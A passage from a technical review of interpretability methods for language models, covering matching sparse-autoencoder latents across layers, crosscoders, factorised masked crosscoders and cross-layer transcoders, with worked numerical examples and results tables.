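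Some latents resemble logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia resembles an AND, since it is almost never active unless two layer-1 latents both are, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A layer-1 latent for the word "Life" resembles an OR, since it is active whenever either of two layer-0 latents is, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

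Neither case is a full logic gate. High necessity means the Estonia latent requires both earlier latents, but not that the two together are enough to activate it. The "Life" case may not involve a computation, because separately trained SAEs can divide the same information differently, into two narrow latents in one layer and a broad one in the next.

In other chains, latents become more specific. One latent at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues have no theory of how this happens. When they set one of a latent's earlier neighbours to zero, the effect on the latent was only weakly related to the correlation between the two, so they treat their links as mainly correlational.

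### Decoder matching in Gemma 2

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matches latents between layers of Gemma 2, Google's 26-layer model, using only their weights. It looks for the one-to-one pairing of two layers' latents that minimises the total squared distance between paired decoder directions.

Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs in which each latent has a threshold $\theta$ and counts as zero until its input exceeds $\theta$. These thresholds grow with depth, as the residual stream does, so the team multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's threshold before matching. This put the vectors at the scale they have in the model and improved the matches.

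They then asked another language model whether the written descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost none did up to about layer 10, but the proportion rose after that. Matched latents in early layers still sometimes activated together. The researchers' main explanation is that the early SAEs differ a lot in how many latents they activate per token. If so, the poor matches would be due more to the SAEs than to the model.

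A one-to-one pairing also gives every latent a partner, even when no good match is left. If "evidence" splits into court evidence and scientific evidence, only one of them can be paired with the original latent, and the other is paired with some leftover latent. The only sign that this second pairing means little is a large distance between the two directions.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped this restriction. In Gemma 2 2B, they matched each residual-stream latent with the latent of highest cosine similarity at each of three possible sources: the stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention block and the output of its MLP. A latent that resembles only its match in the earlier stream was probably carried over, one that resembles only an attention or MLP match was probably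 new, and one that resembles both kinds of match was probably modified. Between layers 14 and 15, this rule predicted the next layer's vector better than the one-to-one pairing.

To test the labels, they checked which of the matched sources were active when the latent was. In Gemma, the most common result was that none were, possibly because of stray activations or wrong matches. The same latent also often had different active sources on different tokens, so a label like "new" describes a latent's activation on a particular token better than the latent itself. From about layer 16, more latents had an active match only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP.

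In Gemma, more latents seem to carry over from one layer to the next in later layers, while in GPT-2 Small fewer did. The studies also used different dictionaries and matching methods, so the difference may not come from the models.

Laptev and colleagues chained their matches into graphs that run through the whole model. Earlier researchers had strongly amplified a latent for London at layer 12 and found that the model began to write about fashion and design. In the graph for this latent, the earlier latents concern fashion, so the London latent may have kept some of that meaning. But errors can add up along a chain. A match with a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, and three such turns in the same plane can add up to 111 degrees, which leaves the direction pointing partly opposite to the original.

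### Deactivation and steering tests

In the feature-flow study, Laptev and colleagues also removed a matched latent's direction from the activations and checked whether the later latent switched off, at layers 6, 12 and 18 on tokens from 35 texts. Removing the most similar latent worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so cosine similarity does contain causal information.

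When a latent had several active sources, removing one of them had less effect, and switching the latent off usually required removing all of them. In many cases the latent stayed active even though none of its matched sources was still active, so the matching had missed some of what produced it.

They also tried to steer the model's output. They started with ten latents for topics such as quantum theory and dark matter, and used the graphs to find related latents in other layers. They then gave the model the opening "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" and suppressed these latents as it continued. Another language model rated how much the text still discussed scientific concepts and how coherent it was.

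Suppressing the matched latents in all layers up to a given depth worked better than suppressing those in one layer, and both worked better than suppressing only the original ten. In a second test, the researchers amplified latents for topics such as weddings or religion. Amplifying them in several layers usually made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

The graphs are therefore useful for steering, but this is weaker evidence that meaning persists across layers. Suppressing a topic in many layers may work because later layers would otherwise write it again, or because the intervention affects more latents in total. It may also work because, as Laptev and colleagues suggest, removing the topic early lets later layers recover general linguistic information.

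### Reusing earlier latents by design

If many latents are carried from layer to layer, separate dictionaries learn the same latents repeatedly. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) proposed the staircase SAE in *SCALAR* to avoid this. The SAE for the first position in the model has one block of latents, and the SAE for each later position has all the earlier blocks plus a new one. A block has the same encoder and decoder directions wherever it appears, but each position has its own biases, which can switch off latents that aren't needed there.

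The test used a character-level transformer with 4 layers and 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. At any given layer, 55 to 75 percent of the active latents came from earlier blocks. This may not be strong evidence for carried features, partly because the earlier blocks make up 50 percent of the second SAE and 80 percent of the fifth. Activating latents evenly from all blocks would therefore give 50 to 80 percent.

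The second reason comes from a variant that Fillingham and colleagues tried. In the standard version, training on a later layer can also adjust the earlier blocks, so a latent in the first block isn't necessarily a feature of the first layer. When they let each block learn only from its own layer, later layers rarely used earlier blocks, and the SAE performed worse than ordinary separate SAEs. If most features kept the same direction across layers, the first layer's latents should have been useful in later layers without adjustment.

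Their benchmark, SCALAR, measures how many connections between two dictionaries a model needs. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each latent in the earlier SAE affects each latent in the later one, and rank these connections.
2. Keep only the strongest $n$ connections and cut the others.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move away from the original ones.
4. Repeat this for many values of $n$ and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

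A small area means that a few connections are enough. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections. Compared with ordinary SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, staircase SAEs scored as follows:

| Computation between the two SAEs | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with its residual connection, toy model | 19% better | 60% better |
| Whole layer, toy model | 29% worse | 63% better |
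| MLP with its residual connection, GPT-2 Small | 23% worse | 39% better |

The relative score divides the absolute score by the number of possible connections, so staircase SAEs benefit from connections they may not use. Around the last layer of the toy model, their absolute score is more than twice as bad as that of ordinary SAEs (4.24 against 1.88), but their relative score is 89 percent better because they have 20 times as many possible connections. Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score fairer, but note that inactive latents can inflate it. The absolute score seems more relevant to someone who has to read the resulting circuit, and by that score reuse helped only in the first row.

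The shared staircase latents were no harder to interpret than ordinary ones. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2 Small, people preferred the ordinary latents 348 times and the staircase latents 342 times, and had no preference in the rest.

### What an intervention adds

Similarity can show that a direction is still present, or that two latents are related, but not that a later layer uses either. For example, if layer 8 writes a France feature and no later layer reads it, the France latents at layers 9 to 20 can still match by every criterion.

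Switching off a latent by removing its predecessor doesn't settle this either. Let $h$ be the stream entering a layer, $g(h)$ what the layer adds, and $a$ the strength of the France direction $d$, which has length 1. If we subtract $a\,d$ before the layer, the France readout after the layer falls by

$$a + d \cdot \big(g(h) - g(h - a\,d)\big).$$

The first term comes from addition alone and is there even if the layer ignores France. A test of use has to look at the whole vector

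$$g(h) - g(h - a\,d),$$

which is how the layer's own output changes. To isolate one layer, an experimenter would give the reduced vector only to that layer and leave the stream itself intact. Laptev and colleagues' deactivation test measured the later latent's activity, which includes the first term. Their steering results do show that something after the intervention responds to these directions, but this need not be the next layer, and for a direction near the end of the model it could be the unembedding alone.

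## What do dictionaries trained on all layers at once find?

A dictionary with fixed directions fails to track a feature whose direction changes between layers, and matching separate dictionaries after training introduces other errors. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, avoids both problems by learning one set of latents for all layers and giving each latent a separate direction in every layer. Researchers still dispute what these latents show about the model.

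### One strength and many directions

A crosscoder reads the residual stream of a token at every layer. If $a^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the crosscoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell\, a^\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell = W_d^\ell f + b_d^\ell .$$

The layers share the strengths $f$, but each has its own encoder and decoder weights. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert ,$$

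where $d_i^\ell$ is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. These directions needn't have length 1. Their length, the decoder norm, measures how strongly the latent appears in that layer.

If layer 10 rotates the direction that represents France, a crosscoder can still use one latent for France, with the old direction at layer 9 and the new one at layer 10.

The penalty adds up the decoder norms, so a latent with norm 1 in each of 18 layers is penalized as much as 18 separate SAE latents. If the penalty instead used the norm of all 18 directions joined into one long vector, it would be only $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, which would favor latents that spread across layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum because it makes the loss comparable to that of ordinary SAEs and allows for layer-specific latents. Merging 18 latents into one is still useful because it frees 17 latents for other features.

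The crosscoder also changes what counts as the same feature. Yun and colleagues followed a fixed direction through BERT, but a crosscoder groups directions that are active on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that these criteria are independent for two SAEs trained at the same place in a model. They measure how far two latents with strengths $p$ and $q$ are active together by

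$$\rho = \frac{\overline{pq}}{\sqrt{\overline{p^2}}\;\sqrt{\overline{q^2}}} ,$$

where a bar denotes the average over inputs. Either $\rho$ or the cosine between the directions can be 1 while the other is 0, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, two latents could share the France direction while one is active only on English text and the other only on French text.

A third criterion compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent. If the rest of the model were a linear map, this similarity would be $\rho$ times the cosine between the two directions after the map. Two latents would then have to be active together at least sometimes to count as having the same effect, but even latents that are always active together could have different effects. Perpendicular directions can also have the same effect, if the map sends them to the same output. The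 proofs don't cover directions in different layers, but those directions can also be active together and have different effects. A crosscoder guarantees that a latent's directions share one pattern of activity, but its loss doesn't measure whether they have the same effect in the model.

### From 13 features to 3

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical model. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three are present in layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs for these five layers need 13 latents:

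| Layer | Features present | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| $L+1$ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| $L+2$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| $L+3$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| $L+4$ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

A causal graph of these latents has 14 arrows. Ten connect a feature to itself in the next layer, and the other four lead from features 1 and 2 to feature 3 in the two layers that compute it. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, and their graph would have two arrows.

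The smaller graph is easier to read, but it no longer shows that two layers contributed to feature 3, or whether the second worked in parallel with the first or amplified its result. So a crosscoder can find features that span layers without showing how they came to span them.

### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer transformer and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each crosscoder latent has 18 encoder and 18 decoder directions to train, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

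The crosscoder's advantage was clearest in describing the whole model at once, where it needed far fewer active latents than the 18 SAEs combined to reach the same MSE. As with the joint SAE for value vectors, this difference could arise merely because features persist across layers.

They also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so there was no typical number of layers beyond which a latent stopped benefiting. No width stood out as the best trade-off between a narrow window and a low loss.

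To see where latents appear, the researchers plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents across layers. Most latents' norms peaked in one layer. Some dropped suddenly on either side of the peak, but many faded gradually, and many latents had substantial norms in most or all layers.

Several things besides how the model treats a feature can shape these curves. The researchers rescaled each layer's activations before training so that every layer counted about equally. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so rescaling shrinks a feature of constant strength more in later layers. Its decoder norm therefore falls even though no layer has weakened it.

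The sparsity penalty also makes weak contributions look weaker than they are. If a feature contributes $s$ to a layer and the crosscoder reconstructs $c$ of it, the loss from that layer is $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, contributions of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15 in three layers are reconstructed as 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so a feature that fades gradually seems to vanish in the third layer.

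Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this effect in practice in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder on one layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For 3,176 latents, the decoder norm was close to zero in the original model, which suggested that chat training had created them. But the original model also had many of the features these latents represented. Sometimes the penalty had pushed the norm to zero, and sometimes the crosscoder had reconstructed the same information through other latents. Both problems were much rarer with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch instead of penalising their strength.

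Minder and colleagues compared models rather than layers, but Lindsey and colleagues' layer crosscoder has the same kind of penalty, so a decoder norm of zero is weak evidence that a feature is absent from a layer. Crosscoders may also describe some layers worse than others. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that reconstruction got worse with depth in all of its crosscoders trained on a model with four MLP layers.

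Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, and grouped the 30 layers by which latents they share. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the late layers formed another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. The result is very preliminary, but it suggests that larger models differ most from small ones in their middle layers.

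### Why do directions drift?

A crosscoder latent can have a different direction at every layer, so researchers can measure how much its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent's norm stayed high. Some latents kept nearly the same direction for as long as they were strong, while one persisted through the whole model with a rapidly changing direction.

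The researchers conclude that later layers do more than pass these features along. Barez and colleagues explain the simpler circuit graphs by saying that crosscoders let features "jump" over layers that leave them unchanged. The finding bears on this explanation because, if a feature's direction drifts between two layers, the layers in between have changed something.

A second experiment suggests what that might be. The researchers trained a crosscoder whose latents read the stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and what the MLP adds to it. The decoder norms showed that some latents appeared only in the stream, some only in the MLP's output, and some in both. Many of the output-only latents seemed more abstract than the latents that fed them. One responded to words for uniqueness, and its inputs were latents for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional".

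The latents that appeared both before and after the MLP are the ones relevant to drift. Their directions in the two places were weakly positively related on average, but the relation varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this to mean that MLPs pass on many features without computing anything new from them, but write them in a different direction.

Suppose the stream represents France as $(1, 0)$ and the MLP copies it to a perpendicular axis by adding $(0,\ 0.87)$. The stream now holds $(1,\ 0.87)$, so the crosscoder's direction for France turns by 41 degrees. But the MLP has removed nothing, and a later head that reads along $(1, 0)$ still receives France at full strength. Decoder directions alone can't distinguish this case from a true rotation, in which the original direction weakens, so a researcher would also have to check how strongly that direction is still present in later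 layers.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their data whether a latent that strengthens over several layers is built jointly by those layers or amplified. A relayed copy is a third possible explanation, because it also makes the decoder vector longer.

### How many layers does a latent depend on?

A latent's decoder norms describe which layers a crosscoder writes it to. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, asked which layers the crosscoder reads it from. They trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and compared two measures.

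**Norm coherence** is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest one:

$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert} .$$

**Functional coherence** replaces the norms with a measure of dependence. Let $z_i$ be the latent's strength on a token, and $z_i^{(-\ell)}$ its strength when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$. Then

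$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\big|z_i - z_i^{(-\ell)}\big|}{z_i}\right], \qquad c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell} .$$

(The researchers add a tiny constant to the first denominator to avoid division by zero.) Both measures range from 1, if one layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers, if all count equally. Here is an invented latent in a crosscoder with four layers, on a token where its normal strength is 2:

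| | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 / 1.0 = 3.6 |
| Strength without this layer | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | |
| Relative change | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 |

By its norms, this latent spans all four layers. But its strength depends almost entirely on layer 8.

Demou and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-410M. Norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2. They conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, because each latent effectively depends on only one or two layers. This is a simplification, since a latent with one dominant layer and seven others that each matter a seventh as much also has a functional coherence of 2.

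High norm coherence may partly be an artifact of initialization. The decoders start with random weights of similar size in every layer, so a latent that is almost never active during training keeps nearly equal norms across layers. Its norm coherence stays close to 8 whether or not it represents anything.

### Factorised weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues suggest two causes for the low functional coherence. A standard crosscoder's weights for different layers are independent, so nothing makes a latent represent the same feature in every layer. The loss also doesn't penalise a latent for depending on a single layer. They designed the factorised masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder, to address both.

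In a standard crosscoder, the encoder weight that connects coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ is a free number. In an fmxcoder it is

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\big),$$

the sum of the diagonal entries of a product of three matrices. One belongs to the coordinate, one to the latent and one to the layer. All latents share the $A$ and $C$ matrices, so an adjustment to $C_\ell$ during training affects how every latent reads layer $\ell$. The decoder has the same form.

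The second change, layer masking, gives each layer's input a 5 percent chance of being replaced with zeros during training, independently for every token. The fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers, so a latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked. At least one of the eight is masked on about a third of tokens.

The table compares reconstruction error with the results of a classification test. The test picks the single latent that best identifies a category, such as a programming language or a person's profession, and averages the F1 scores over six datasets.

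| Model | Measure | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | MSE | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | MSE | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | MSE | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MSE | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
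| | F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation improved both measures on every model but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking alone to a standard crosscoder also left coherence at about 2, but combining masking with factorisation roughly doubled it. In further runs on Pythia-410M, coherence rose steadily with the masking probability and reached about 4 at 10 percent. Shrinking the matrices to as little as an eighth of the parameters hardly affected coherence.

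So the independent weights don't by themselves explain the low coherence. The factorisation restricts the latents very little. For Pythia-410M, each latent's encoder matrix $B_i$ has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries of its own, compared with 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 free encoder weights per latent in the standard crosscoder. Multiplying out the three matrices of an unmasked fmxcoder gives an ordinary crosscoder with the same latents and the same error. The standard crosscoder could therefore have represented a solution with half its actual error on GPT-2 Small, but training didn't find it. Better training might improve standard crosscoders considerably, but their coherence would probably stay low without masking, judging by the better-trained fmxcoders.

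F1 was highest without masking, even though coherence was low, and fell by 5 to 9 points with masking. A latent that reads only one or two layers can therefore recognise a concept very well.

Demou and colleagues argue that coherent latents are more meaningful. In the fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for negative words such as "regret" and "despise" had 7.0. Latents for digits, closing brackets and word fragments had 1.0. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort latents into those that represent a concept and those that represent a surface pattern:

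| Model | Concepts, standard crosscoder | Concepts, fmxcoder | Surface patterns, standard crosscoder | Surface patterns, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, and the table omits those that don't clearly fit either description. The fmxcoders found 3 to 13 times as many concepts, but this comparison covers only the version with both changes. Since factorisation alone gave the best F1 scores, it may account for much of the gain. Demou and colleagues also note that the judge isn't always reliable, and that each result in their main tables comes from a single training run.

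### Is a latent that reads one layer local?

The conclusion that standard crosscoders mostly find local features depends on equating the layers a latent reads with the layers where its feature is present. These can differ if the layers repeat each other. Suppose France has strength 1 in all eight layers, and the encoder reads it from layer $\ell$ with weight $w_\ell$. The latent's strength is

$$z = \sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot 1 ,$$

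which equals 1 for any weights that add up to 1. Reading everything from layer 8 gives a functional coherence of 1, and reading an eighth from each layer gives 8. The latent has the same strength on every token in both cases, so the decoder can reconstruct all eight layers equally well. Nothing in the reconstruction loss favours one encoder over the other.

Reading several layers could still help if each layer had its own noise, because averaging would reduce it. But much of the interference with a feature in the residual stream comes from other features, which later layers also carry forward, and averaging doesn't remove interference that is the same in every layer.

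There is good evidence that layers repeat a lot of information. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a fixed linear map plus a constant to predict the residual stream at one layer from an earlier layer. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, this explained a large share of the later layer's variance, though the share shrank as the layers got farther apart. They then trained SAEs only on the part the map couldn't predict. When they replaced the residual stream at several Gemma layers at once with reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with these SAEs, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

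This suggests that one layer is often enough to read a feature, but it doesn't prove it for every feature, because a few strong directions can account for most of the variance while many weak features remain unpredictable. Similar layers can also still contribute to the computation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates that large transformers pass through few statistically distinct states relative to their number of layers, but warns against concluding that they use only a few layers.

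The surface patterns are the clearest reason to doubt that a feature with low coherence is local. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the latents whose directions matched best between layers 5 and 6 were overwhelmingly those that respond to a single token, such as the name "Cruz" or "Matt". A digit can be detected from the token embedding, and its vector stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it. Demou and colleagues' digit detector is consistent with this, since it reads from one layer but has a norm coherence of 5.8 out of 8, which suggests that the feature helps to reconstruct most of the others.

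A truly local feature would in fact need an explanation. For France to be present in the residual stream at layer 9 only, layer 10 would have to cancel it. (A feature that first appears in the last of the eight layers would also look local, simply because the crosscoder doesn't see further.)

Masking makes high coherence ambiguous too. For the France feature with strength 1 in all eight layers, an encoder that reads one layer loses the feature on 5 percent of tokens, giving an average squared error of 0.05. An encoder that takes an eighth of its reading from each layer has an average squared error of 0.008. Training will therefore tend to make the encoder read any repeated feature from several layers, even if a single block wrote it and the rest ignored it. High coherence after masking is fair evidence that many layers carry information about a feature, but weak evidence of how many layers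 computed it.

When Lindsey and colleagues let each crosscoder latent read only one layer, the crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents for the same performance. But these latents could also write only to that layer and later ones, and this limit on writing, rather than the limit on reading, may explain much of the gap. For example, a feature that the crosscoder reads best at layer 12 but that already exists at layer 6 would need a second latent for the earlier layers.

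Better tests would keep a latent's pattern of activity fixed and measure how well each layer alone can predict it. For a France latent with low functional coherence, a researcher could train a linear readout on each of the eight layers. If all eight readouts work, the feature is present in every layer and the crosscoder mainly reads it from one. If only the readout from the preferred layer works, the feature is probably local, or a linear readout can't recover it from the other layers. Functional coherence can't distinguish these cases because it removes a layer without letting the encoder adjust to the remaining ones.

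Testing whether layers build a feature jointly requires intervening inside the model. Replacing layer 8 with zeros at the crosscoder's input doesn't change the model's computation, so layer 9 has already used whatever layer 8 wrote. As in the test for amplification, a researcher has to cancel layer 8's contribution before it reaches layer 9. *Functional Depth Is Learned* splits a layer's update into independent and dependent parts. A researcher could then apply the same split to a single feature by measuring both parts along the latent's direction in layer 9.

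These tests should give different results for three kinds of feature:

| Feature | Layers that can predict it alone | Functional coherence without masking | Result of cancelling layer 8's contribution in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 writes it, and layer 9 removes it | Layer 8 | 1 | It disappears |
| Layer 8 writes it, and later layers leave it alone | Layer 8 and all later ones | Undetermined | It disappears from all layers |
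| Layers 8, 9 and 10 build it in parallel | Layer 8 and all later ones, increasingly well | Undetermined | The parts from layers 9 and 10 remain |

Researchers could first test the two coherence measures on artificial activations, where they choose in advance which features are local, carried or jointly built. If features that the researchers placed in all eight layers get a functional coherence of 2 in a crosscoder, then a value of 2 in a language model doesn't show that its features are local.

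## Do cross-layer tools report the model's own computation?

Crosscoder latents describe what the residual stream contains, but not which layers computed it. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a related dictionary that imitates the MLPs, so researchers can use it to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. But a CLT can produce the right outputs through a different computation than the model's.

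### Direct links to later layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a CLT to predict the output of every MLP in a model. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads and $y^\ell$ is what this MLP adds, the CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k\to\ell}\, a^k .$$

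JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Each latent reads from a single layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP in that layer and in each later layer. If a France latent at layer 8 has strength 2, with direction $(1, 0)$ for layer 8 and $(0,\ 0.5)$ for layer 12, it adds $(2, 0)$ to the predicted output of layer 8 and $(0, 1)$ to that of layer 12, whatever happens in layers 9 to 11. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a latent writes only to its own layer, so it can affect layer 12 only by changing the input to later layers.

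Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_k \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i^k\rVert\, a_i^k\big),$$

where $D_i^k$ is the vector we get by joining all decoder directions of latent $i$ in layer $k$. Unlike the crosscoder penalty, which adds the lengths of the directions, this one favours latents that write to many layers. The tanh also levels off at 1, so once a latent is strongly active, writing more costs almost nothing.

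To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the CLT, add its errors back as constants, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation. The result matches the model's output on that prompt by construction. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

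$$a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J_\ell$ maps a vector from layer $\ell$ to where $t$ reads, through residual connections and frozen heads. The weights of all edges into a latent sum to its input before the JumpReLU.

The graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote sports in general, and the other leads from Jordan's name to latents about basketball. The graph shows what the heads moved between tokens, but not why they attended to those tokens.

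### Shorter graphs, similar responses to interventions

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on an 18-layer model, using 10 million latents for each method. They scored the resulting graphs on completeness and replacement. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens rather than to error nodes.

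| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from token to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

CLTs also had better reconstruction and interpretability than PLTs with the same number of latents. The largest CLT had a normalised error of about 11.5 percent with 88 active latents per token. But a CLT for 18 layers has about nine times as many decoder weights as PLTs with the same number of latents. With equal training compute, CLTs were better than PLTs on some measures and about equal on others.

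Path length alone may explain most of the difference in replacement score. If every step of a path kept the share of influence that completeness measures, a CLT path would keep $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of its influence and a PLT path $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores. The CLT's graph would then be more complete mainly because its paths have fewer steps at which to lose influence, so its score is meaningful only to the extent that those short paths are.

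CLTs also get high replacement scores on models from outside Anthropic. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report scores of about 0.8 for CLTs they trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Interventions are a better test of whether the short paths exist in the model. Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. But they point out that such experiments are almost certain to confirm a latent's direct effects. The experimenter injects the latent's decoder directions and measures the result along another latent's encoder direction, which is also how the graph calculates the edge. Only the further effects, such as those of the second latent on a third, really test the graph.

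A stricter test makes the same small change to the model and to its replacement, then compares their responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. PLTs gave broadly similar results, though their error was smaller after one layer and then accumulated slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. The CLT therefore had no clear advantage on this test, which is the measure closest to this section's question.

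A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens paths, which can simplify a graph but can also hide steps the model takes. For a prompt about capitals, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT merges into latents at layer 1. This is convenient if the later layers only amplify the feature. But in the PLT graph, Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful here. They add that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's.

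### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Other researchers made this concern concrete with a tiny network whose computation they had set by hand. Its inputs $a, b, c, d$ are each 1 (true) or −1 (false). The answer is true if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first MLP layer computes

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1), \end{aligned}$$

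and the second combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

For $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$, the first layer gives $e=g=1$ and $f=h=0$, so $i=1$. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ becomes 0 and so does $i$. All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

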